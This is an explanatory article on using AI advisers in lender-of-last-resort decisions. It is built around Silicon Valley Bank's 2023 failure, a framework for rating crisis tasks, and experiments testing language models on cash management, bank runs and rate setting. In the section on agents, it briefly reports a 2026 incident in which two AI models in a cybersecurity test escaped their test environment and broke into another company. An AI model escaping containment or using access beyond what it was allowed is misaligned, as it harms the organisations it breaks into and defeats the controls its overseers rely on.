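# Relying on AI advice in financial crisis management and lender-of-last-resort decisions

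## What a lender of last resort decides, and where AI advice enters

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent institutions, or supports a market, when private funding disappears. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) does this for American banks mainly through its discount window, where banks can borrow against collateral. Many central banks can also give emergency liquidity assistance, which is a loan to a particular institution outside normal operations. Officials may have only hours to decide on such a loan, often using out-of-date figures. An AI adviser is any AI system whose estimate, ranking or recommendation reaches the people who decide the crisis response. Whether it would help depends on what they have to decide.

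### How a solvent bank fails in a run

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on demand and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that are repaid over years. On an ordinary day, withdrawals and new deposits roughly cancel out, so the bank needs only a little cash. In a run, withdrawals far exceed new deposits, and the bank has to sell assets quickly.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans, and owes its depositors $92 billion. It is solvent, with a surplus of $8 billion. Depositors then ask for $30 billion in a day. The bank uses all its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20 billion. If hurried buyers pay 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell almost $29 billion of loans at a loss of about $8.6 billion, which is more than its surplus. The bank was at first only illiquid, meaning it couldn't pay what was due that day, but the sale makes it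 insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. A depositor who understands this has a good reason to withdraw early, even if she thinks the loans are sound.

A central bank can stop the sequence because it can create money. If it lends the bank the $20 billion against the loans, the bank does not have to sell them. Henry Thornton, a banker and member of Parliament, worked out much of the reasoning in 1802, and Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, made it famous in *Lombard Street* (1873). Their rule is usually summarized as "lend freely to solvent borrowers, against good collateral, at a high rate."

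The central bank has to lend freely because rationing cash gives everyone a reason to rush for it. Collateral protects the central bank if the borrower fails, and the central bank normally applies a haircut, the percentage it deducts from the collateral's value when deciding how much to lend. With a 10 percent haircut, bonds worth $100 million support a loan of $90 million. The high interest rate deters banks that could borrow elsewhere. Lending only to solvent borrowers limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will probably bear the loss. Bagehot himself focused mostly on the collateral. He wanted the Bank of England to lend against whatever counted as good security in ordinary times, regardless of what it would sell for in a panic.

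### The parts of the decision

The rule leaves officials with at least six questions.

*Is there a run?* Large withdrawals can also come from a payroll date or one big client, and a rumour may come to nothing.

A lender of last resort decides whether the borrower is solvent. The answer can depend on the accounting convention, and in a crisis officials rarely have time to revalue the borrower's loan book.

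*What is the collateral worth?* Officials need to know the price of the securities, where they are held, whether another lender already has a claim on them, and whether the central bank's rules allow it to take them. When Signature Bank of New York tried to borrow in March 2023, the Fed refused to accept some of its loans as collateral because the borrowers had foreign limited partners, according to *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025), a law article that argues for easier emergency lending.

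The central bank must decide how much to lend and on what terms, and the terms can matter as much as the sum. On 12 March 2023 the Fed announced a new programme that would lend for up to 12 months and value collateral at par (face value) instead of the usual market value (MUFG, *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). Bonds lose market value when interest rates rise but keep their face value, so the change let banks borrow more against the same bonds.

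*What should officials announce?* News of support can calm depositors, or it can tell them that their bank needs support.

*When should officials stop lending and move to resolution*, the orderly winding-up of a failing bank?

The central bank cannot wait for a final answer to one of these questions before taking up the next, because the answers affect each other. A successful announcement shrinks the run, so the bank needs a smaller loan. A generous valuation of the collateral allows a larger loan but exposes the central bank to a larger loss if the bank turns out to be insolvent.

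### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 10 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of its deposits were above the federal deposit insurance limit, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank had put much of the money into long-dated bonds before interest rates rose. One portfolio, carried on its books at $91.3 billion, had a market value of $76.2 billion. The gap nearly equalled the shareholders' equity of about $16 billion.

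The Federal Reserve's own review does not cover the hours of the run, because its *Preface* (2023) ends coverage at 8 March. The California regulator and congressional auditors published accounts of the run, and several details about the wire transfers come from newspaper reporting. All times below are Pacific.

**Wednesday 8 March, evening.** SVB announced that it had sold almost all of a second bond portfolio at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB's parent company.

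From opening on **Thursday 9 March**, SVB customers asked to withdraw roughly $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, in about eight hours, or more than $5 billion an hour. These figures come from the state regulator's review, which its commissioner submitted to the Senate in *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (Hewlett, 2023). At the peak of the 2008 run on Washington Mutual, previously the largest American bank run, depositors took out $2.8 billion in a day. SVB's withdrawals sped up from morning into afternoon, and the bank warned the regulator that it might not be able to meet them.

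According to press reports cited by Scott and Kortje, the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington learned of the run around noon Pacific time, 3 p.m. in the East. Fedwire, the system that carries securities to the Fed as collateral, would close four hours later.

That afternoon, SVB asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion. The Home Loan Banks are government-sponsored lenders to banks. They cannot create money, so they sell debt to investors and lend out the proceeds. The San Francisco bank could not fill the request. *Federal Home Loan Banks*, a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that the San Francisco bank's officials blamed market conditions, the size and late hour of the request, and their need to understand the situation. To protect itself, the lender also cut SVB's credit limit that day from 25 percent of SVB's assets to zero.

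SVB next asked the Home Loan Bank to send the Fed $20 billion of the collateral it held. The Home Loan Bank first had to complete several steps, including recalculating how much collateral SVB's outstanding loans required, and could not finish them that day. SVB then asked BNY Mellon, which held SVB's securities, to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon's own cut-off had passed, but it agreed to try.

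**4 p.m.** The Fed wanted a test trade before the real transfer, but Fedwire closed before the test could happen. The Fed did not extend the deadline, and Scott and Kortje could not establish why. They take this episode from the Wall Street Journal. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* also describes it and has the same headline as the Journal's article, so the two accounts are probably a single source.

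At close of business, SVB's cash balance stood at minus $958 million. The sources differ on how much it had paid out. The California regulator counted about $36 billion withdrawn and $6 billion still in the queue, while Scott and Kortje inferred from the balance sheet that the bank had paid out about $41 billion.

**Overnight and Friday 10 March.** State and federal officials worked through the night. SVB's managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on Friday. BNY Mellon's transfer reached the Fed that morning, too late to help. California took possession of the bank at 8:39 a.m., by Hewlett's account, and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. Scott and Kortje put the closure at 8:15, before the bank opened.

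It is doubtful that a missed wire deadline caused SVB to fail, because Scott and Kortje estimate that the bank needed about $101 billion to meet every withdrawal request through Friday, and the stranded securities came to $20 billion. A loan on Thursday evening would have cleared the overdraft and might have calmed some depositors, though nobody can say how many. It is still disputed whether SVB had enough collateral to borrow the full amount. Scott and Kortje believe that it did, particularly if the Fed had cut its haircuts or valued bonds at par. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that the bank lacked the cash or collateral to keep up, but the Fed has not published the calculation behind that statement.

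The word "insolvent" had more than one meaning in the SVB case. California's order, as quoted in Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), called SVB insolvent because it had become "incapable of paying its obligations as they come due". Under the definitions used here, that is illiquidity. Scott and Kortje insist that the bank was solvent throughout, which is true if its bonds are valued at cost and barely true if they are valued at market prices. An adviser asked whether SVB was solvent could correctly have answered yes or no, depending on what the official meant by "solvent".

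Two other banks had more success in moving collateral. Signature Bank's custodian also failed to get securities to the Fed on the Friday evening. GAO reports that the Home Loan Bank of New York solved this by giving the Fed first claim on about $7.1 billion of collateral that it already held. Signature borrowed, but New York's regulator still closed it on Sunday. First Republic, in San Francisco, reached a similar agreement over the weekend and borrowed as much as $109 billion from the discount window. It lasted until 1 May. By then the interest on its emergency loans exceeded what it earned on its assets, which is one way lending at Bagehot's high rate can weaken the bank it is meant to save.

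In SVB's resolution, the FDIC moved all the bank's deposits, insured or not, into a temporary bridge bank that opened on Monday 13 March (FDIC, 2023). At least 22 American banks had runs that month, according to Federal Reserve System economists cited in Richmond Fed (2024). Protecting depositors above the insurance limit helped to stop the panic, but it also gave large depositors less reason to be careful next time.

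### Three kinds of adviser, and where each might have helped

GAO's account of the attempts to lend describes emails, phone calls and legal agreements, but no AI system. Imagining an AI adviser in these three days still helps to separate three things that people call AI advice.

A statistical model takes in figures and returns a probability, such as the chance that a bank will lose a tenth of its deposits by the following night. On Wednesday evening, such a model could have used the uninsured share of deposits, the bond losses and the falling share price. An estimate of 30 percent would have been useful only if it had led someone to act, for example by calling BNY Mellon that night and running the test trade first thing on Thursday. Probabilities have the advantage that officials can later check them against what happened, provided there are enough cases. But runs like this one had no precedent.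 In 2008, bank supervisors considered a 2 percent loss of deposits in a day a stress scenario.

A large language model, trained on a great deal of text, can read documents and write a reasoned recommendation. The natural time to use one would have been Thursday morning, to work out where SVB's collateral was. SVB asked the Home Loan Bank for a loan, then asked it to transfer collateral, and only then turned to BNY Mellon, and each attempt used up part of the afternoon. A model given the agreements and cut-off times might have written that the Home Loan Bank must sell debt before it can lend $20 billion, that the Fed requires a test trade, and that the transfer from BNY Mellon should therefore start at once. Officials could have checked these claims against the documents. The model could also have drafted Sunday's announcement or argued the case for resolution, but officials would have had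 much less to check that work against.

An AI agent takes actions through software as well as giving advice. With the right permissions, it could have submitted the test trade, recalculated the collateral or moved the securities itself. These actions might have accounted for most of the time saved, but a mistake in them would have committed public money or changed who had a legal claim on an asset. Whether an AI system is an adviser or an agent depends more on its permissions than on the model. Danielsson (2026) makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, when discussing a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He attributes the autonomy to connecting the model to tools, data and permissions. A central bank that gives its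 language model access to the payment system therefore changes it from an adviser into an agent, even without retraining it.

None of the three could have kept Fedwire open past 4 p.m. or spared the Home Loan Bank the need to find investors. They could have started the work earlier, but a bank can also do that without AI. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its review, faults SVB for having no workable plan to get cash under stress. In July 2023 the federal regulators encouraged banks to practise using the discount window with small transactions from time to time. A bank that does so has sorted out its paperwork before it needs the money. Any claim for an AI adviser in this part of the decision ought to be compared with what that practice already achieves.

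### What central banks are known to use

As of October 2026, no central bank appears to have disclosed using AI advice in an actual emergency lending decision. This is weak evidence that none has, because central banks often keep emergency loans confidential for a time, and an analyst who asks a language model to summarise a bank's accounts may never mention it in a report.

The best public evidence comes from a related field, how central banks manage their own reserves. In a 2025 survey described in OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*, 61 percent of central banks said that AI did not yet meaningfully support their operations. OMFIF, a research organisation that follows central banks, also held discussions with ten of them. Those that used AI mostly had it scan market news, flag anomalies and summarise reports, and they kept it away from decisions with serious financial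 or political consequences. The institutions furthest ahead with AI were also the most worried about it. The survey is more than a year old, and much may have changed.

Danielsson's slides, dated August 2026, still describe adoption by the authorities as slow. He singles out the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. He expects most other authorities to end up using the same few commercial models as the firms they oversee. The banks that may need to borrow have moved faster, and he counts their treasury departments, which manage their cash, among the largest users of AI in banking. So a bank may come to the discount window with AI-assisted figures while the official handling its request has none.

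Ordinary predictive models have a longer history in supervision. Before SVB failed, the Fed was using a family of models called BETR to help decide how closely to examine regional banks. The Fed's Office of Inspector General later recommended that the Fed assess whether those models suited banks that were growing fast or had unusual business models, and SVB fit both descriptions. This is about as close as the public record comes to showing that a model influenced how officials handled a bank that later needed a lender of last resort, and it concerns examinations in the years before the run.

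Central bankers have started to discuss the subject publicly. On 5 October 2026 the Austrian central bank hosted a conference in Vienna with the Yale Program on Financial Stability and others. The programme, published by SUERF (2026), a European network for research on money and finance, lists a panel called "Lender of last resort in times of digital finance and artificial intelligence: Bagehot revisited". The panellists, from the European Central Bank, the Bank of England, Yale and elsewhere, were asked to discuss whether Bagehot's rule needs restating and whether emergency liquidity assistance needs adjusting.

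The day's main lecture was *The role of central banks in managing financial crises in times of rapid change* (2026), by Pablo Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, he said that online banking, social media, stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) and AI could all make future crises faster, and he called for stronger regulation to limit moral hazard. His point about AI concerns its use by depositors, traders and banks. The programme also focuses on that use, and none of its printed questions is about whether the lender itself should take advice from an AI system.

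## Which crisis tasks AI can be trusted with

It makes more sense to judge crisis tasks one at a time than to give a single verdict on AI in emergency lending, because the tasks range from urgent clerical work, such as finding out which bonds a custodian holds, to political decisions, such as changing the law over a weekend to save a bank. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) propose a way to judge them in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, revised in June 2024. Their argument is based on economic theory and past crises, and the paper contains no experiment.

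### Six questions about a task

Danielsson and Uthemann put six questions to any task that a financial authority might give to an AI system.

1. *Data.* Does the system have enough data to learn from, or do other factors, which may be missing from any training set, materially affect the advice?
2. *Mutability.* Must the AI obey a fixed set of rules, or does the regulator update the rules in response to events?
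3. *Objectives.* Can officials give the AI clear objectives and monitor its actions against them, or are the objectives unclear?
4. *Authority.* Could one official take the decision, does it need a committee's approval, or do many bodies share it?
5. *Responsibility.* Does private firms' use of AI make it harder for the authorities to monitor misbehaviour and decide who is responsible? In particular, can they clearly assign responsibility for damage to humans?
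6. *Consequences.* Are the consequences of a mistake "small, large but manageable, or catastrophic"?

Fraud detection and compliance rank highest for AI use in the authors' own ratings, because data are ample, the rules rarely change and mistakes are small. Handling the failure of a small bank ranks in the middle. When a large bank fails, relevant data are rare, every rule can change, several authorities share the decision, and responsibility is often unclear.

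These ratings reflect the authors' judgement and come without weights for combining them. The fifth question is mostly about AI inside private firms, so only its second half applies to a central bank's own AI adviser. A more capable model would improve only some of the answers. It might cope better with thin data or a vague objective, but it would not let a single official take a decision that belongs to a committee.

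### Four tasks from a crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann rate bank failures as a whole. The table below applies their questions separately to each of four steps in a rescue. The table's ratings are inferences from their criteria and from the events at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

| | Collecting and summarising positions | Valuing collateral | Recommending a loan | Designing a rescue that needs new law |
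|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ample, if the adviser has access | Ample for traded bonds, thin for loans that rarely sell | Few comparable cases | Almost none |
| Mutability | Low | Low until officials change the valuation rule | Partial | Full |
| Objectives | Clear | Clear once officials choose the rule | In conflict | Settled during the negotiation |
| Authority | One official | One department | Usually a committee | Ministers, parliament and several authorities |
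| Responsibility | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Clear on paper | Often unclear |
| Consequences | Small if someone checks | Moderate | Severe | Very severe |

Of the crisis tasks, collecting positions is the one AI can best be trusted with. On the Thursday of SVB's run, somebody had to establish how much cash the bank had, which lender had a claim on which bonds, and when each transfer system closed. The scarcity of past crises limits statistical models, but a language model can read a custody agreement it has never seen before. It is more likely to lack access to the records it needs. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how information stays inside firms and separate authorities, and sometimes doesn't even pass between a central bank's supervisory and statistical units. An AI adviser without the Federal Home Loan Bank's records could have written a tidy summary of SVB's collateral that didn't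 show some of it was already pledged. If nobody noticed, the consequences would no longer be small, because the central bank might lend against bonds that another lender could seize.

Valuing collateral is a similar task as long as officials don't change the valuation rule. The rule matters because the book value and market price of one of SVB's bond portfolios differed by $15.1 billion. On Sunday 12 March, the Fed announced a new programme that would value bonds at par. An adviser that used market prices would have been following the rules on Saturday, but would have undervalued the same bonds under the new programme. The available price data also varies with the type of collateral. Government bonds have a new price every few seconds, while a loan to a start-up may never have been sold.

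Officials deciding on the loan itself have conflicting objectives. They want to stop the run, avoid losing public money and discourage other banks from relying on rescue. An AI system told only to minimise the central bank's losses would lend little and late. Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the general problem with EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that beat human players at a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. No rule forbade this, but a human admiral would not have needed a rule to avoid it. Human lenders can also pursue narrow objectives, as the Home Loan Bank of San Francisco did when it cut SVB's credit limit to protect itself.

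In Danielsson and Uthemann's table, the ratings for a loan also depend on how far the trouble has spread, which can change in a weekend. On Thursday, SVB's request concerned one regional bank. By Sunday the authorities were designing support for the whole banking system, which moves the case from the row for small failures towards the row for severe turmoil. An AI adviser set up for small failures would need someone to tell it that the situation had become more severe.

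A rescue that needs new law is the crisis task least suited to AI on nearly every criterion. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Switzerland's handling of Credit Suisse in 2023 as a case where existing law was an obstacle. They also draw on a legal study by Katharina Pistor, which found that courts and politicians tend to accept the suspension of a law that blocks the most effective response to a crisis. An AI adviser that treats the law as fixed will therefore rule out the option that ministers eventually choose, but one that treats it as negotiable has little basis for judging which laws parliament would be willing to change. Ministers, regulators and bankers work that out when they meet, partly by disclosing information they had kept confidential.

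A language model could still draft the bill, or compare the plan with earlier ones such as Sweden's division of failed banks into "good" and "bad" banks in 1992. Danielsson and Uthemann doubted that AI could invent such a solution, because it was poor at extrapolation and nuance. This part of their argument is the most likely to be out of date, since it rests on the models of 2024. They also argue that only elected leaders have the standing to approve a rescue that redistributes large sums or bypasses a law, and that point still holds.

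The six questions assess whether AI suits a task, but officials in a crisis want to know whether it would do better than they would alone. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that people struggle with crisis resolution for the same reasons AI does, and that help would be most valuable there. A low rating therefore doesn't rule out using AI for a second opinion, but officials need some evidence of how good that opinion is. For the loan recommendation, the evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested language models in simulations of three related jobs: managing a bank's cash, deciding whether to join a run, and setting interest rates. None of the three experiments involved asking a model whether to lend to a failing bank.

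### Consistent advice can still be wrong

The first task is cash management, which is done on the borrower's side. A bank's cash manager decides how much money to keep ready for the day's payments and which payments to send first. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Desai of the Bank of Canada gave this job to OpenAI's o3, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. They wrote three short scenarios, ran each one ten times in fresh sessions, and counted how often o3 gave its most common answer.

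In the simplest scenario, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may arrive in the next period. The model held back the two small payments in all ten runs. It kept doing so in every run as the researchers lowered the chance of the urgent payment from 50 percent to 0.5 percent, and did so in seven of ten runs at 0.1 percent. Raising the sums to billions of dollars made no difference. Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as prudence, which it may be, but the prompt did not specify the cost of a delay, so nobody can judge whether holding back two payments for a one-in-a-thousand risk was sensible.

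The second scenario does allow a check. The bank again has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 in the current period and a 50 percent chance of facing an urgent $10 payment in the next. In nine out of ten runs, the model sent the $1 payment and held back the $2 payment.

Sending the $1 payment leaves the bank with $9, so it can make the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrives. Sending the $2 payment instead would leave $8, and the urgent payment would still depend on the incoming $2. By choosing the $1 payment, the model settled half as much for the same chance of a shortfall, although the shortfall would have been $1 smaller. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the choice is "not fully optimal". Their table still records nine consistent answers because it measures repetition, not correctness.

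In a third scenario, the model had to recommend how much money a bank should set aside at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5 percent. The bank had to pay $5 in the first period and faced a 90 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. It had a 99 percent chance of receiving $5 in each period. The model recommended $5, as it did in eight of ten runs, and put the risk of having to borrow later at 0.00045.

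That figure is far too low. With $5 set aside, the bank can make the urgent payment on time only if both incoming payments arrive. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. Multiplying by the 90 percent chance that the urgent payment is needed gives about 1.8 percent, roughly forty times the model's estimate. The error was harmless here, since setting aside another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents for certain and a shortfall would probably have cost well under a dollar. A central bank sizing a $20 billion loan could not count on a similar error being harmless. An official who looked only at the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect the calculation behind it.

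The paper's abstract calls the recommendations "calibrated". Strictly, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The experiment did not test this, or compare the model with human cash managers. The researchers repeated the key scenarios with GPT-5 and got consistent results, but by late 2026 newer models had replaced both GPT-5 and the original model. The newer models may well not make the arithmetic error, but the weakness in the scoring would remain whichever model was tested.

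A test of clerical work gave a more encouraging result. Aldasoro and Desai had an AI agent fill in an online form about payment decisions without help. When questions described a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million and now wanted to send several payments of $50 million, the agent tended to ask for human review. In a policy brief on the tests, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people in charge.

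A lender of last resort should not copy the model's caution. A commercial bank with $10 has good reason to keep some back, but a central bank can create money and, under Bagehot's rule, should lend freely. Caution can even do damage among commercial banks, because when one bank delays a payment, another has to wait for its income. Aldasoro and Desai mention the danger of gridlock but tested only one bank at a time.

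### Guessing whether others will run

An official deciding on a loan needs to judge what depositors will do next, while depositors are guessing what other depositors will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, models this problem as a game. A fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can choose to withdraw their money now or stay. Each investor who withdraws gets 1, and those who stay share what the fund earns later, which depends on the strength of its investments. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and those who stay bear the loss.

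Suppose the investments will return 1.2 for each 1 invested. If everybody stays, each investor gets 1.2, which beats leaving. If 20 others leave, the fund has sold assets worth 25 and has 25 left for 30 people, so each gets 25/30 × 1.2 = 1. If all 29 others leave, the last investor gets about 0.79. The best choice is therefore to do what most others do, unless the investments are very weak or very strong. Economists call this kind of danger endogenous risk because it comes from the participants' reactions to one another.

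The researchers filled the 30 places with two kinds of AI. The first was Q-learning, a simple method that starts with no knowledge and learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained these investors in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 games each. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which read a description of the game and reasoned about it. Each language-model investor was a separate copy with the same instructions, and the researchers ran three rounds with them.

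Both kinds of investor behaved sensibly when the investments were very weak or very strong. In between, the Q-learning investors all switched from leaving to staying at the same point, while the copies of R1 split because they had different expectations of one another. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some assumed that each was equally likely. The copies split even though they calculated the payoffs accurately. The researchers extracted from the model's reasoning the number of departures at which staying would stop paying, and it matched the correct value almost exactly. At a return of 1.2, the copies put it at 20, as in the example above.

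The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed, while keeping the average return the same. R1 hardly changed its behaviour, but the Q-learning investors began to leave even when staying was clearly better on average. Each failure lowered the value they attached to staying, and once they were routinely leaving, they rarely found out that staying usually paid. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves.

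The split among the copies of R1 is the more useful finding for a lender of last resort. An official who asks a language model once whether depositors will run gets one answer, perhaps with a convincing argument, but another copy with the same information might argue the opposite just as well. Even though Anand and colleagues had set R1's randomness to its minimum, small numerical differences between runs led to different reasoning. Asking twenty times would at least reveal the disagreement, but the official still wouldn't know which copies were right, because the game has two possible outcomes and theory does not determine which will occur.

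The wording of the question also affected the copies' choices. Fewer copies chose the equivalent of leaving when the researchers removed every reference to funds and money and called the choices A and B. Giving each investor a slightly different private signal about the fund's strength also made the copies more consistent. They all reasoned in the same way, and their choices differed only because their signals did.

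*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, says that the experiment's insights extend to bank runs. The logic carries over, but the game has no central bank. If the fund could borrow against its assets at no cost instead of selling them at a loss, early departures would no longer hurt those who stayed, and in the model the range in which a panic is possible would disappear. A lender of last resort tries to achieve this. A forecast of a bank run therefore depends on whether depositors expect the central bank to lend, and the experiment offers no evidence on how well a language model would handle that. The experiment also used only one language model, in a version that later DeepSeek models had overtaken by 2026, and all 30 investors were copies of it, whereas real depositors differ from one another.

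### How hard to respond

The experiment closest to a central bank's own decision concerns interest rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve-member group that sets the Fed's main rate. They gave twelve copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o the biographies and known views of the real members, along with the economic data available at the time. The simulated members formed opinions, discussed them and voted on a proposal from the chair. The simulation covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, each starting from the rate the real committee had last set.

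The simulated rate differed from the real one by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A forecaster who always predicted no change would have been off by 12.6. At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate, the simulation's average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for the no-change forecast. The simulation also got the direction right at about nine meetings out of ten.

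Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Fed committee was less accurate at the meetings that most resemble an emergency. On 15 March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, the Fed cut its rate by 100 basis points. The simulated committee cut by about 35, the largest error in the sample. In January and March 2008, the Fed cut by 75 each time, and the simulated committee cut by about 35 and 40. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the pattern as choosing the right direction but understating the size of the change. In October 2008, however, their table shows the simulated committee cutting by 100 basis points and the real one by 50. Because the simulation erred in both directions, an official could not correct its advice simply by making every cut larger.

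GPT-4o's training data presumably covered most of these meetings, and when asked directly, the model could state the outcome of 97 percent of them. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation did not rely on this recall, because it should then have got the famous emergency cuts right easily. They also found similar accuracy at the 22 meetings after the training data ended in October 2023. This is reassuring about ordinary meetings, but the 2008 crisis and the pandemic both came before that date, so the test provides no evidence of how the simulation would perform in a crisis that was not in the training data.

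Forecasts made before the Fed's decisions would be better evidence, but so far there are very few. An early version of the system predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, and the Fed left the rate unchanged both times. Each forecast was off by only 12.5 basis points, and the finished version gets both right in hindsight. The researchers have since started publishing each forecast in the week before the meeting.

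In another experiment, they replaced four of the twelve simulated members with policymakers known for favouring higher rates, or with four known for favouring lower ones. Over four meetings in an invented slump with high inflation, the two committees' rates ended up 168 basis points apart on identical data. The character assigned in the prompt therefore had a large influence on the decision. A central bank's lending adviser told to think like a deposit insurer might well recommend a different loan from one told to think like Bagehot.

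The other experiment removed parts of the discussion. Accuracy hardly changed, and a fixed voting formula applied to the members' first opinions did about as well as the full debate. But dissent rose by roughly 40 percent without the opening round or the chair's introduction. Discussion made the copies agree without making them more accurate. Together with the split among the investors in Anand and colleagues' study, this suggests that a central bank consulting several copies of a model should record their first answers separately, because a unanimous recommendation reached after discussion would look like stronger evidence than it is.

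Public pressure could also sway the copies. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told every member that the president was publicly demanding a cut of 100 basis points, the committee's rate fell by about 10 basis points, although the message contained no economic information. A public demand for a rise moved it up by a similar amount. This matters in a crisis because a failing bank's owners and large depositors will also make public demands.

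Even a perfect score in this experiment would be limited evidence that AI can be trusted with emergency loans. The committee chooses and publishes one number about eight times a year. Emergency lending decisions are rare, and each involves whether to lend, how much, at what haircut, for how long and what to announce. The simulation was also scored on how well it matched what the Fed did, whether or not the Fed was right. An adviser trained to imitate officials in March 2023 might have learned to wait until Thursday afternoon to start moving collateral.

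Central banks have the material for a more direct test. Danielsson and Uthemann list records of past rescues among the data that authorities already hold, and they suggest asking AI systems to respond to hypothetical crises. Testers could give a model the file on a troubled bank as it stood at a given hour and ask whether to lend, how much and against what collateral. They could not simply reuse SVB, because a model that can recall nearly every Fed meeting could probably also recall what happened to that bank. The cases would have to be confidential, heavily disguised or invented. Grading the answers would be even harder, because nobody knows what SVB's depositors would have done on Friday if the Fed had lent on Thursday night.

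## Judging a model that has learned mostly from calm periods

An adviser that passes tests on past rescues may still fail in the next crisis, because that crisis may not resemble anything it learned from. Statisticians call such a difference between the conditions of training and use "distribution shift". A model that learned how fast depositors leave when they had to queue at a branch would face this shift once they had banking apps. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial crises are an especially bad case because they are rare, each differs in its details, people behave differently when their survival is at stake, and policy itself changes behaviour.

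### Why crises are hard to learn from

The typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann take this figure from the 2018 edition of a crisis database, which Laeven and Valencia (2026) have since extended to cover 1970 to 2025 in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*. At the older rate, those 56 years would contain little more than one crisis year per country. Pooling all 38 OECD members would give about 50, but many of those belong to the single crisis of 2008. The financial system produces enormous amounts of data every day, but that doesn't help much because the data come from the middle of the range of outcomes and not from the extremes, as Danielsson (2025) points out in the lecture slides *AI and financial stability*.

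Danielsson and Uthemann trace every crisis to the same three weaknesses. Financial institutions borrow heavily, everyone wants the safest and most liquid assets once trouble starts, and nobody can see clearly who is in trouble. But a model has to detect these weaknesses in specific data, and the relevant data change from one crisis to the next. In 2008 the main damage came through subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) that banks had packaged into complex securities, and analysts realised only afterwards which data would have revealed it. A model trained on 2008 to look for borrowers likely to default would have found little wrong with Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, which lost value because interest rates rose.

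Danielsson and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. That seems too strong, since officials can see a danger and lack the power or the will to act. A weaker claim is enough for the argument. Dangers that officials recognise and deal with in time never enter the data as crises, so the recorded crises are disproportionately the ones that few people were looking for.

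The premise about survival concerns endogenous risk, which market participants create by reacting to one another. Economists contrast it with exogenous risk, which a model can estimate from past prices without accounting for those reactions. Suppose five banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds. On an ordinary day, one bank sells $100 million of them and the price falls by 0.1 percent. A model that extrapolates from this would predict that selling $10 billion lowers the price by 10 percent. But a 10 percent fall might force the other four banks to sell too, and the market would then have to absorb up to $50 billion.

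According to Danielsson's slides, a bank facing a moderate loss does best to absorb it and perhaps buy from those who are selling, but a bank that can survive only by selling sells as fast as possible. Data from calm periods therefore contain many price falls that attracted buyers and very few that set off more selling.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that people adapt their decisions to the rules they live under, so a pattern that a model learned under one policy may disappear under another. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, a model that learned from earlier bank runs might now overestimate how quickly uninsured depositors leave, because some of them may expect the protection that SVB's depositors received. But depositors may instead doubt that the authorities would do it again, and data from the earlier runs can't show which is true.

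Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control behaviour. For example, an AI adviser might find that banks with plenty of cash on the last day of the quarter rarely need emergency loans, and the central bank might then offer those banks smaller haircuts on their collateral. Every bank would then have a reason to borrow cash for that one day, and the reported figures, though accurate, would no longer separate the safe banks from the weak ones.

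These two problems are especially awkward for a lender of last resort, because officials want to compare what will happen if they lend with what will happen if they don't. Danielsson says that a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, would need policy experiments in its training data to learn the difference. Central banks do not run such experiments, which would mean letting some banks fail at random. The result, which he calls "wrong way risk", is that a model has the least information for the decisions that matter most.

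### Right on average, wrong in the crisis

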